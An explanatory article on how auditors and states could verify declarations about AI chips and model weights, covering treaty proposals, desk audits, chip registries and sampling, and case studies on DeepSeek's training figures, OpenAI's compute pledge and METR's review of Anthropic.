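# Verifying developers' declarations about AI compute and model weights

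## What a declaration about compute or weights says, and why it is hard to check

Verifying a declaration about AI means checking whether a developer, a data center operator or a state has told the truth about the computing hardware and AI models it holds. A company might declare that it has shut down a cluster of chips, a laboratory might say that it has deleted a dangerous model, and a government might say that nobody on its territory is training a model above a certain size. The declaring party makes the statement, and the verifier has to decide whether to believe it. The verifier may be an auditor, a regulator, an international body or a rival government.

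Current AI models are neural networks. In practice, each consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs data through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference and does not change the weights. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run it, even without the developer's consent.

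Training and inference both use compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. Nvidia's H100 chip performs 989 trillion of them a second at a precision common in AI work, and analysts convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States. One H100 would need about 96 years to do that many, so developers wire thousands of chips together in data centers.

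### Four kinds of declaration

A declaration can be about chips or weights that the declaring party has either surrendered (given up) or withheld (kept, but held back from some use or from other people), which makes four kinds.

A party can surrender chips by handing them over, shutting them down or destroying them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state would have to count a broken or surplus chip as a working one until an international technical body had certified its destruction.

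A party can declare that it is withholding chips from a particular use, usually training large models. It promises only to avoid that use, and the chips stay in place and keep working. Under Article VII of the draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, operators could have to declare what their chips are running. An international agency could rerun the declared work at its own facility to check whether the description was accurate.

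A developer surrenders weights by deleting them or passing them to a custodian. The closest provision in Scher and colleagues' draft would require developers, on request, to give the technical body checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during or after training. Inspectors could then study the model, but the developer would keep the original. Full surrender would also require the developer to delete or hand over every other copy.

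In the ordinary commercial case, a company sells access to a model over the internet and keeps the weights to itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants this to remain the rule for the most capable models under Plan A, its proposed US-China deal. The unofficial *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the group's reasons, which are that covert projects could use published weights to speed up their own research and that users can easily remove a published model's trained refusals to help with, say, a biological weapon.

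### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The distinction comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For decades its inspectors verified a state's first report location by location and tacitly assumed that it listed everything. Richard Hooper, who had managed the reform of this system, described in an article for the IAEA (2003) how the discovery of a secret weapons program in Iraq in the early 1990s ended that assumption.

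Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s but declares only 99,000, all in sealed storage, and lists their serial numbers. An inspector who visits and reads every serial number will find every chip on the list, and so will confirm that the list is correct without learning that it is incomplete. The 1,000 undeclared chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days at full rated speed, or in a little over three weeks at half speed. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run larger than 10²⁴ FLOP.

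An inspector can confirm an item on the list by checking one place, but confirming that nothing is missing would require searching everywhere else. A single undeclared chip would show that the list is incomplete, but no practical number of searches that find nothing can prove it complete.

Nuclear inspectors therefore approach completeness indirectly. Hooper's tests include whether a state's imports and production fit its declared program, whether inspectors have examined every plausible route to weapons material, and whether the state has explained every inconsistency. He adds that these tests require a high level of cooperation from the state. The process is also slow, although the agency has been inspecting since the 1960s. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* gives the agency's results for the 137 states that had granted it wider access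 on top of a full inspection agreement. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61, it could conclude this only about the declared material, because it was still assessing whether anything undeclared existed.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the same split for compute in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The verifier has to check declared uses, confirming that a model and its outputs were produced as the developer claims and have the properties the rules require. It also has to rule out undeclared uses, both inside known data centers and in hidden ones or large scattered collections of chips. They consider only uses of thousands of chips for months at a time, so the verifier doesn't have to find every chip. That limit is sensible, but it may not stay adequate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed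 to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that held for three years, a hidden stock of chips that was too small to matter at the start could reach capabilities that had originally required 27 times as much compute.

All four kinds of declaration raise both questions:

| Declaration | Correctness: what the verifier can look at | Completeness: what the verifier must rule out |
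|---|---|---|
| Chips surrendered | The listed chips are in storage or destroyed | The party has other chips |
| Chips withheld from a use | The declared work ran as described | These chips, or others, also did the forbidden work |
| Weights surrendered | The file is gone from the named machines, or a custodian has it | Another copy survives |
| Weights withheld from others | The file sits on the named, guarded machines | Somebody outside has a copy |

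For anything stored as a file, a hash commitment makes the middle column much easier. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one bit gives a different one, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. The declaring party computes the fingerprint of a set of weights, for example, and deposits it with the verifier while keeping the weights secret. If the party later has to produce the file, the verifier recomputes the fingerprint, and a match means that the file has not changed since the deposit. A hash commitment doesn't help with the right-hand column, because the party may have deposited the fingerprint of a decoy, and a copy of the model with one weight altered has a new fingerprint even though it works just as well.

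### Why chips are easier to check than weights

Most proposals for verifying AI start from chips, for reasons that the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) sets out. Developers of the most advanced models need large amounts of compute. Large clusters fill buildings and draw a great deal of power, so outsiders can find them. Governments can deny chips to a buyer, and inspectors can count them. Few firms are involved, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Ordinary computers are a poor substitute because delays and memory limits waste much of the rated computing power of many small chips working together, as Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

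The board contrasts chips with data and algorithms, which people copy and share easily. Weights are also easy to copy and share. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so examining the file can't reveal how many copies exist. The computer that made the copy may have logged the transfer, but the declaring party usually runs that computer and keeps the log.

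A declaration of chips is easier to check for completeness than a declaration of weights. Chips are countable, and their sellers keep records, so a verifier can compare the total a party declares with the total that manufacturers shipped to it. No such records exist for copies of a weights file. Destroying a chip reduces the number in existence by one, but deleting a file leaves an unknown number of copies.

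Even when a chip is in a registered building, nobody can tell by looking at it whether it is running inference or forbidden training. The UN board also notes that developers can escape checks based on hardware location by renting data center capacity in another jurisdiction.

Verifiers can exert some control over hidden weights through chips, because weights are useless without chips to run them. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies of the model at once, takes far more hardware. Control over chips therefore does more to limit how widely someone can use a hidden model than to stop them from using it at all.

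### Who would declare, and to whom

As of December 2026, no binding international rules require anyone to declare chips or weights. Developers do make declarations under domestic law, in response to disclosure statutes and to orders to individual companies, such as the one the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026. The UN board notes that the EU, the United States and China all have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, and warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

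The presidents of the United States and China agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the dialogue began, only Beijing had announced it as a formal outcome. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. After a further meeting in November, President Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

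Only proposals specify what a state might have to declare. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the stricter of the two most developed ones. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025) into facilities open to inspection. It would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. The clusters left outside would be too small to do much, since sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not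 yet exist.

They also reject a purely voluntary register, arguing that China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Intelligence agencies and police would therefore have to look for chips independently of what each state declared.

Plan A appeared in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends it through a scenario in which the two governments act in time to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Each country publicly declares its compute, and all new training stops until the parties have agreed to open their research to one another. There is no single global regulator; as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, each country regulates its own companies while the others check. Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments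 take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones (98.5% of them, by the project's estimate) and move them into licensed data centers called "whitesites", which the other side's auditors can inspect.

Alexander calls the arrangement trustless because each side could accept it while expecting the other to cheat. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties must still trust the baseline declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and the bodies that settle disputes. He is only partly right about the baseline, because the plan also traces chips through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. A state that wanted to understate its stock would have to get around those records too. His objection about the hardware is harder to answer. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to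 need another one to two years of work, but according to the project's own assessment, which Friedman cites, core work on physical inspection and reporting integrity has not started or is behind schedule.

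## Auditing the documents behind a declaration

A verifier can learn a good deal before visiting any site by doing a desk audit, in which the declaring party hands over its records and an auditor compares them with the declaration, with one another and with any copies that outsiders hold. The outside copies matter most because a company willing to file a false declaration can also falsify its own records, but it can't easily change those of its suppliers, electricity company or bank.

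### From invoices to informants

Purchase and lease records let an auditor check how many chips a party has and when it got them. The auditor can confirm most entries with someone other than the buyer, because the seller has a matching invoice and a bank or customs office often has a record of the deal. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes using customs and bank records to find undeclared chips. Customs officers would look for imports far larger than a region's declared data centers need, and banks would flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. A party could try to evade these checks by buying through shell companies, or by using older or locally made chips.

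Chips become hard to follow after the first sale. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. An auditor who relied on the original invoices would have recorded the wrong country and user for those chips. Procurement records can also expose a buyer. Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026) used them to trace chips to institutions that should not have had them. Auditors need lease records as much as purchase records, since a developer can train a model entirely on chips it has never owned. Registries that track each chip by serial number are an attempt to keep chips traceable after the first sale.

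Power bills can show whether chips are running, and roughly how many. They are better evidence than the operator's own records because the electricity company produces them, unless the site generates its own power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.5 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling. In the earlier example, a developer declares 99,000 H100s in sealed storage and hides another 1,000. If the hidden chips run on the same meter, they add 1.5 megawatts to a load that should be close to zero, and the auditor will notice. But if the 99,000 chips are in use, the site draws roughly 150 megawatts, and the auditor can't distinguish an extra 1% from ordinary changes in workload and weather. Wasil and colleagues likewise expect coarse energy data to reveal only large violations.

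A job scheduler is software that assigns a cluster's chips to tasks. Its log lists each job's start time, end time and number of chips, so auditors can use it to test a claim that chips did only permitted work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier confirms the entries. The operator must then show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

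A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, takes about 281,000 of them at full rated speed, so the verifier has to account for about 96% of the month's chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of that size. Over a year the share rises to 99.7%. Breakdowns and idle time can easily exceed the remaining 0.3%, so the operator would also have to prove that its idle chips were idle. Unless a cloud company rents out the chips and bills for them by the hour, nobody else has a copy of the log, so the verifier has to test the entries, mainly by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs.

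Access logs can help an auditor check claims about model weights because they record who opened or copied a file, from which machine, and who entered the room where it is stored. The developer's own systems produce these logs, and an administrator with enough privileges can often edit them. If the developer gave the auditor a hash commitment of the log every day, it could not rewrite the log later without detection, but it could still copy the weights in a way the system does not record. A developer that says it has deleted a model may add a sworn statement, but that also comes from the party being audited.

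Auditors talk to staff because records cover only what somebody chose to record. Interviews let them check whether the paperwork matches what people did, and learn of clusters or projects that no document mentions. Other employees can confirm the account. But they all depend on the company for their pay, and the company often decides who speaks and about what. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, partly because a determined employer could otherwise block its staff from contacting the verifier.

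Whistleblowers come forward without the company's consent, so they are one of the few sources that can test whether a declaration is complete. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be useful for checking claims about chips, models and development practices. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 three informants revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The firm paid $415 million, of which the informants received $83 million. Paying for tips works less well against a project that few people know about, and a small staff can run a thousand hidden chips. A tip is also rarely enough on its own, because the verifier still needs a document or a site visit to confirm it.

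### Checking a training run by arithmetic

An auditor can test several of these records against each other with one formula:

**training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time**

Peak speed is the rate in the chip's specification. Utilization is the share of that rate the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

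The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known declaration of this kind. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in 2.788 million GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip). The H800 was Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed. The declared total is 1,361 hours, or 57 days, per chip. At full speed, the cluster could have performed 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

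The model's size and training data give a second estimate of the total. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text), two to compute the output and four to work out the corrections. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. For both figures to be right, the chips must have run at 33% utilization, which is believable. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 analysis by Will DePue, assumes 35% for runs of this kind and estimates that V3 needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips.

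| Input | Declared value | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek only |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | DeepSeek only |
| Peak speed | 989 trillion FLOP per second | Nvidia |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | Anyone, from the published model |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | DeepSeek only |

The agreement is reassuring, but DeepSeek supplied both the GPU-hours and the token count, and the arithmetic would have worked out just as well if it had halved both in its report. The token count can be roughly checked against the common guideline of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Using that guideline, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the declared figure. Its cost formulas then give about 2.5 million GPU-hours, against the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Developers do depart from the guideline,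 so this makes a large lie unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

An auditor also has to settle on a numerical precision before using the formula. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and DeepSeek did much of the training in an 8-bit format, for which an H800's rated speed is about twice the 989 trillion operations per second used here. Measured against that higher speed, utilization was nearer 17%. A company that wanted to make a run look smaller could quote whichever peak speed gave the lower total.

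### DeepSeek's run and DeepSeek's stock

DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million made headlines in January 2025. There may be no invoice for that amount, because DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying its GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also excludes earlier research and trial runs from the figure. Many readers nevertheless took it as the cost of building DeepSeek's AI, and skeptics responded with estimates of everything the company owned. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that it had around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H800.

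The two claims don't conflict. Over 57 days, 50,000 chips supply 68 million GPU-hours, of which the declared run would have used about 4%. The rest could have gone to experiments, other models or serving users, so the run doesn't show that the stock was small. DeepSeek had declared one run but never its total stock of chips. It disclosed a little more in September 2025, when it acknowledged in material accompanying a *Nature* paper that it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them in preparatory work.

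In 2026 the argument turned to where newer chips had come from. In February a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced generation, which US rules bar from export to China. The official thought the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government got its information, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American hardware from the model (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, The Straits Times). In June, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a possible route, reporting that officials worried Chinese firms had acquired the chips through subsidiaries abroad.

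In November, Unemployment Labs published technical evidence drawn from model weights. The pattern in a model's random starting weights depends partly on the chip that generated them, so Unemployment Labs recovered traces of the starting values from published models and searched for the hardware settings that would reproduce them. DeepSeek-V3 matches Hopper chips, while both versions of DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, match Blackwells. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, enough for chance alone to produce a match of about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation). Six models from four Chinese companies match Blackwells, and their strongest evidence ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose hardware the developers had disclosed.

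This is strong evidence about the chip on which DeepSeek created the V4 weights. DePue says that it supports but doesn't prove the further claim that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells, and that it doesn't establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. The method also can't settle whether DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s or H100s, which export law treated differently, because both chips leave the same fingerprint. It works only on published weights and doesn't show how many chips a developer holds, so outsiders can still only estimate DeepSeek's total stock.

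### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A declaration can also fail because it is unclear what would count as breaking it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over the next four years.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These accounts are consistent and come from people in a position to know, but they don't quite establish a breach because of how OpenAI worded the promise.

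To check OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team, an auditor would first need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI did not publish that figure, or say whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received. If the figure was 10,000 chips, a fifth of them running for four years comes to about 70 million chip-hours. OpenAI could have provided those evenly, at 2,000 chips a year, or provided nothing for three years and 8,000 chips in the fourth. On the second schedule, the team could have received no compute before it was dissolved without OpenAI breaking its pledge. The share would also shrink as OpenAI grew, since a fifth of the original stock is 2% of a stock ten times as large. The wording also left unclear which projects counted toward the total.

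OpenAI could easily have made the pledge checkable by stating a number of H100-equivalent hours for each quarter, listing the qualifying projects and letting an outside auditor read the scheduler log. OpenAI would still have produced the log itself, but the team would have known whether it matched the compute they received, and they had good reason to complain if it didn't.

### METR's review of Anthropic

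METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing so far to an outside audit of a leading developer's internal records. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which Anthropic had made a public claim about in its August risk report. METR did not audit a compute declaration.

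The claim matters because Anthropic has attached a promise to it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold, which the company meets when it observes or expects its progress to run at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. According to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez), Anthropic plans by that point to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. The company therefore has an interest in when the threshold is met.

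From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, internal surveys and documents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The interviews followed a scope agreed in advance that excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic declined to provide information in a few cases. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

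METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact anything non-public. In return, METR could disclose the redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but it doesn't explain why no regulator or second auditor should see them.

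A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), deals with the August report directly. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its threshold by then. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version, but gave a central estimate just below two in the private version. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

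The public sentence was true if the estimate was 1.97, but it was misleading because readers could not know that the company's uncertainty range spanned the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones.

In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions. Both episodes show that a reviewer with access can catch a weak argument or a selective summary. A false record would be harder to catch, because nearly everything METR read in 2026 came from Anthropic. METR itself had said of an earlier review that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

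### How much an auditor's word is worth

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a scale for such differences, with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. At the highest, they can rule out deception large enough to matter. The paper placed the best practice of January 2026 at level 1. As a near-term goal for the leading developers, it recommended level 2, which involves more non-public information and less reliance on company statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. METR's autumn review probably went past level 1 in the depth of its access, although it covered one question rather than the whole company.

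A rival state's declaration about compute or weights calls for level 4 on the scale, but a desk audit can't reach that level because the declaring party produces so much of the evidence.

Auditors also have to be clear about what they are checking. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own safety policy, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the policy is good enough. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission compliance reviews. A company could pass such a review with a policy that requires very little, just as OpenAI could have passed a review of its 20% pledge by interpreting the wording generously.

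Brundage and colleagues also propose ways to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit, and observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and industry in either direction. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor. They also want an alternative to the usual arrangement in which the audited company pays, and a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

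METR partly avoids the payment problem. It is funded by donations and accepts no fee, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models). METR says on its website that it uses these for evaluations, research and engineering. The access matters more than the tokens, because a reviewer that needs an invitation for its next report has a reason to be gentle in this one, whoever pays its salaries. METR's published criticisms are the best evidence that it has resisted this pressure so far. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report on its own authority, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so.

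### Legal duties and penalties

Developers take more care over their statements when they can be fined for lying. California, New York and the European Union all now have laws that penalize false statements about advanced AI, though only the EU's covers compute directly.

| Law | What developers must provide | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports on new models, and notice of critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
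| New York's RAISE Act | Similar documents, and notice of incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Technical documentation, including training compute, training time and energy use | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |

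California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3, and puts its heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. It forbids all covered developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The law does not require companies to disclose how many chips they have. But if a large developer wrote a pledge like OpenAI's into its framework and then misreported its compliance, California's attorney general could sue. The law also bars retaliation against employees in safety roles who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel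 for such reports. Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general will be able to sue over false statements and missing reports.

The EU's rules come closer to a compute declaration. A provider must document how much compute went into training, and the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings further duties. Since August 2 the European Commission can demand the documents, evaluate the model and fine a provider for information that is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. This covers a developer that tells the truth about one run but leaves out another that the Commission asked about. However, openly licensed models below the systemic-risk threshold are largely exempt from the documentation, so a run of V3's declared size could escape it. An EU fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover, while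 California can fine a company at most $1 million for a single violation.

None of these laws places an outsider in the company to see its records before it chooses which ones to show. Anthropic has voluntarily promised to host embedded evaluators, an arrangement McCandlish describes as separate from METR's review. In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would require AI companies to host government evaluators. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Two rival proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would set up a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. As of December 4, none of the three had become law.

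## Counting the chips a developer has declared

A desk audit gives the verifier a list of chips and some reason to believe or doubt it. A stronger check requires comparing the list with the hardware. Randomly checking listed chips can be a fairly cheap way to do this, but finding chips missing from the list requires other methods, all of which have gaps.

### Sampling a registry

A chip registry has one entry per chip, giving its serial number, model, owner and location. The operator updates it whenever a chip moves, breaks or changes hands. Plan A would extend registration to the whole supply chain. According to Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, chip factories, their customers and data centers would all register with their governments and submit to inspections, and customers would need further permission to resell chips. Alexander compares this to US controls on drugs such as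 Xanax, arguing that it would annoy the chip industry without creating a surveillance state.

To check an entry in the declaration, an inspector goes to the listed rack and reads the chip's serial number. A cheater can easily copy a label onto a dead or cheaper chip, so the inspector should also have the chip run a calculation at its rated speed, or sign a message with a private key that the manufacturer stored inside it. Checking 100,000 chips this way would take a very long time, but checking a random sample gives most of the assurance.

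If a fraction *f* of the entries is false, because the chip is missing or a fake has taken its place, a randomly chosen entry is genuine with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* randomly chosen entries are all genuine is 1 − *f* multiplied by itself *n* times. The inspector therefore finds at least one false entry with probability

**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 (1%) are missing or fake. An inspector who checks 100 chips at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one that is missing or fake, and checking 300 raises the chance to 95%. If only 100 chips (0.1%) are missing or fake, 300 checks give a 26% chance, and the inspector needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, 95% detection takes 3/*f* checks, where *f* is the fraction of declared chips that are missing or fake.

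The number of random checks needed to detect a given percentage shortfall barely depends on the size of the stock. Three hundred checks will expose a 1% shortfall in ten million chips about as reliably as in ten thousand. But 1% of ten million is 100,000 chips, a gap no verifier could accept. Detecting a shortfall of 1,000 chips, or 0.01% of that stock, takes about 30,000 checks.

The result also depends on how the inspector draws the sample. The operator has to fix the registry first, for instance by depositing a hash commitment of it, and must have no way to predict the draw or to move chips between the draw and the check. Servers usually hold eight chips each, and somebody removing chips would probably take whole servers. An inspector who opened 38 servers and tested all 304 chips inside would therefore have made only 38 independent checks, with a 32% chance of catching a 1% shortfall.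 If half of the fakes pass the test, the inspector needs twice as many checks. Operators can also deceive inspectors on site, and a larger sample does not solve that.

Real shortfalls can be far larger than 1%. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If Megaspeed had declared all 136,000 chips at those sites, 37% of its entries would have been false, and seven random checks would have had a 96% chance of finding a false entry. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. A verifier would need evidence beyond a count to learn where they went.

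Sampling can't reveal chips that were never on the list, however many entries the inspector tests.

### From the factory to the owner

To find omissions, the verifier needs a total that the declaring party did not supply. Chip accounting builds one from the records of manufacturers, sellers and shippers:

**unexplained chips = delivered − resold − destroyed − declared**

Suppose manufacturers' records show that a developer received 120,000 chips. It declares 100,000, proves that it resold 15,000 and has certificates showing that 3,000 were destroyed. The other 2,000 could be uncertified scrap, a clerical error or a hidden cluster, and the developer has to account for them. Nuclear inspectors make similar comparisons for plutonium, as in the dispute over North Korea's declaration.

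The method suits AI chips because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, describes the bottlenecks. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips and dominates the packaging process that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Each model of AI chip has a fixed amount of this memory, so a verifier could use memory sales to count the chips a second way.

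Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data center, and halt production at any factory whose output they can't track. They expect this to work for new chips because nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. If they are right, the verifier has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. However, they don't examine how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was tracking its own factories' output, which is a serious omission because a rival's domestic records are the hardest for a verifier to check.

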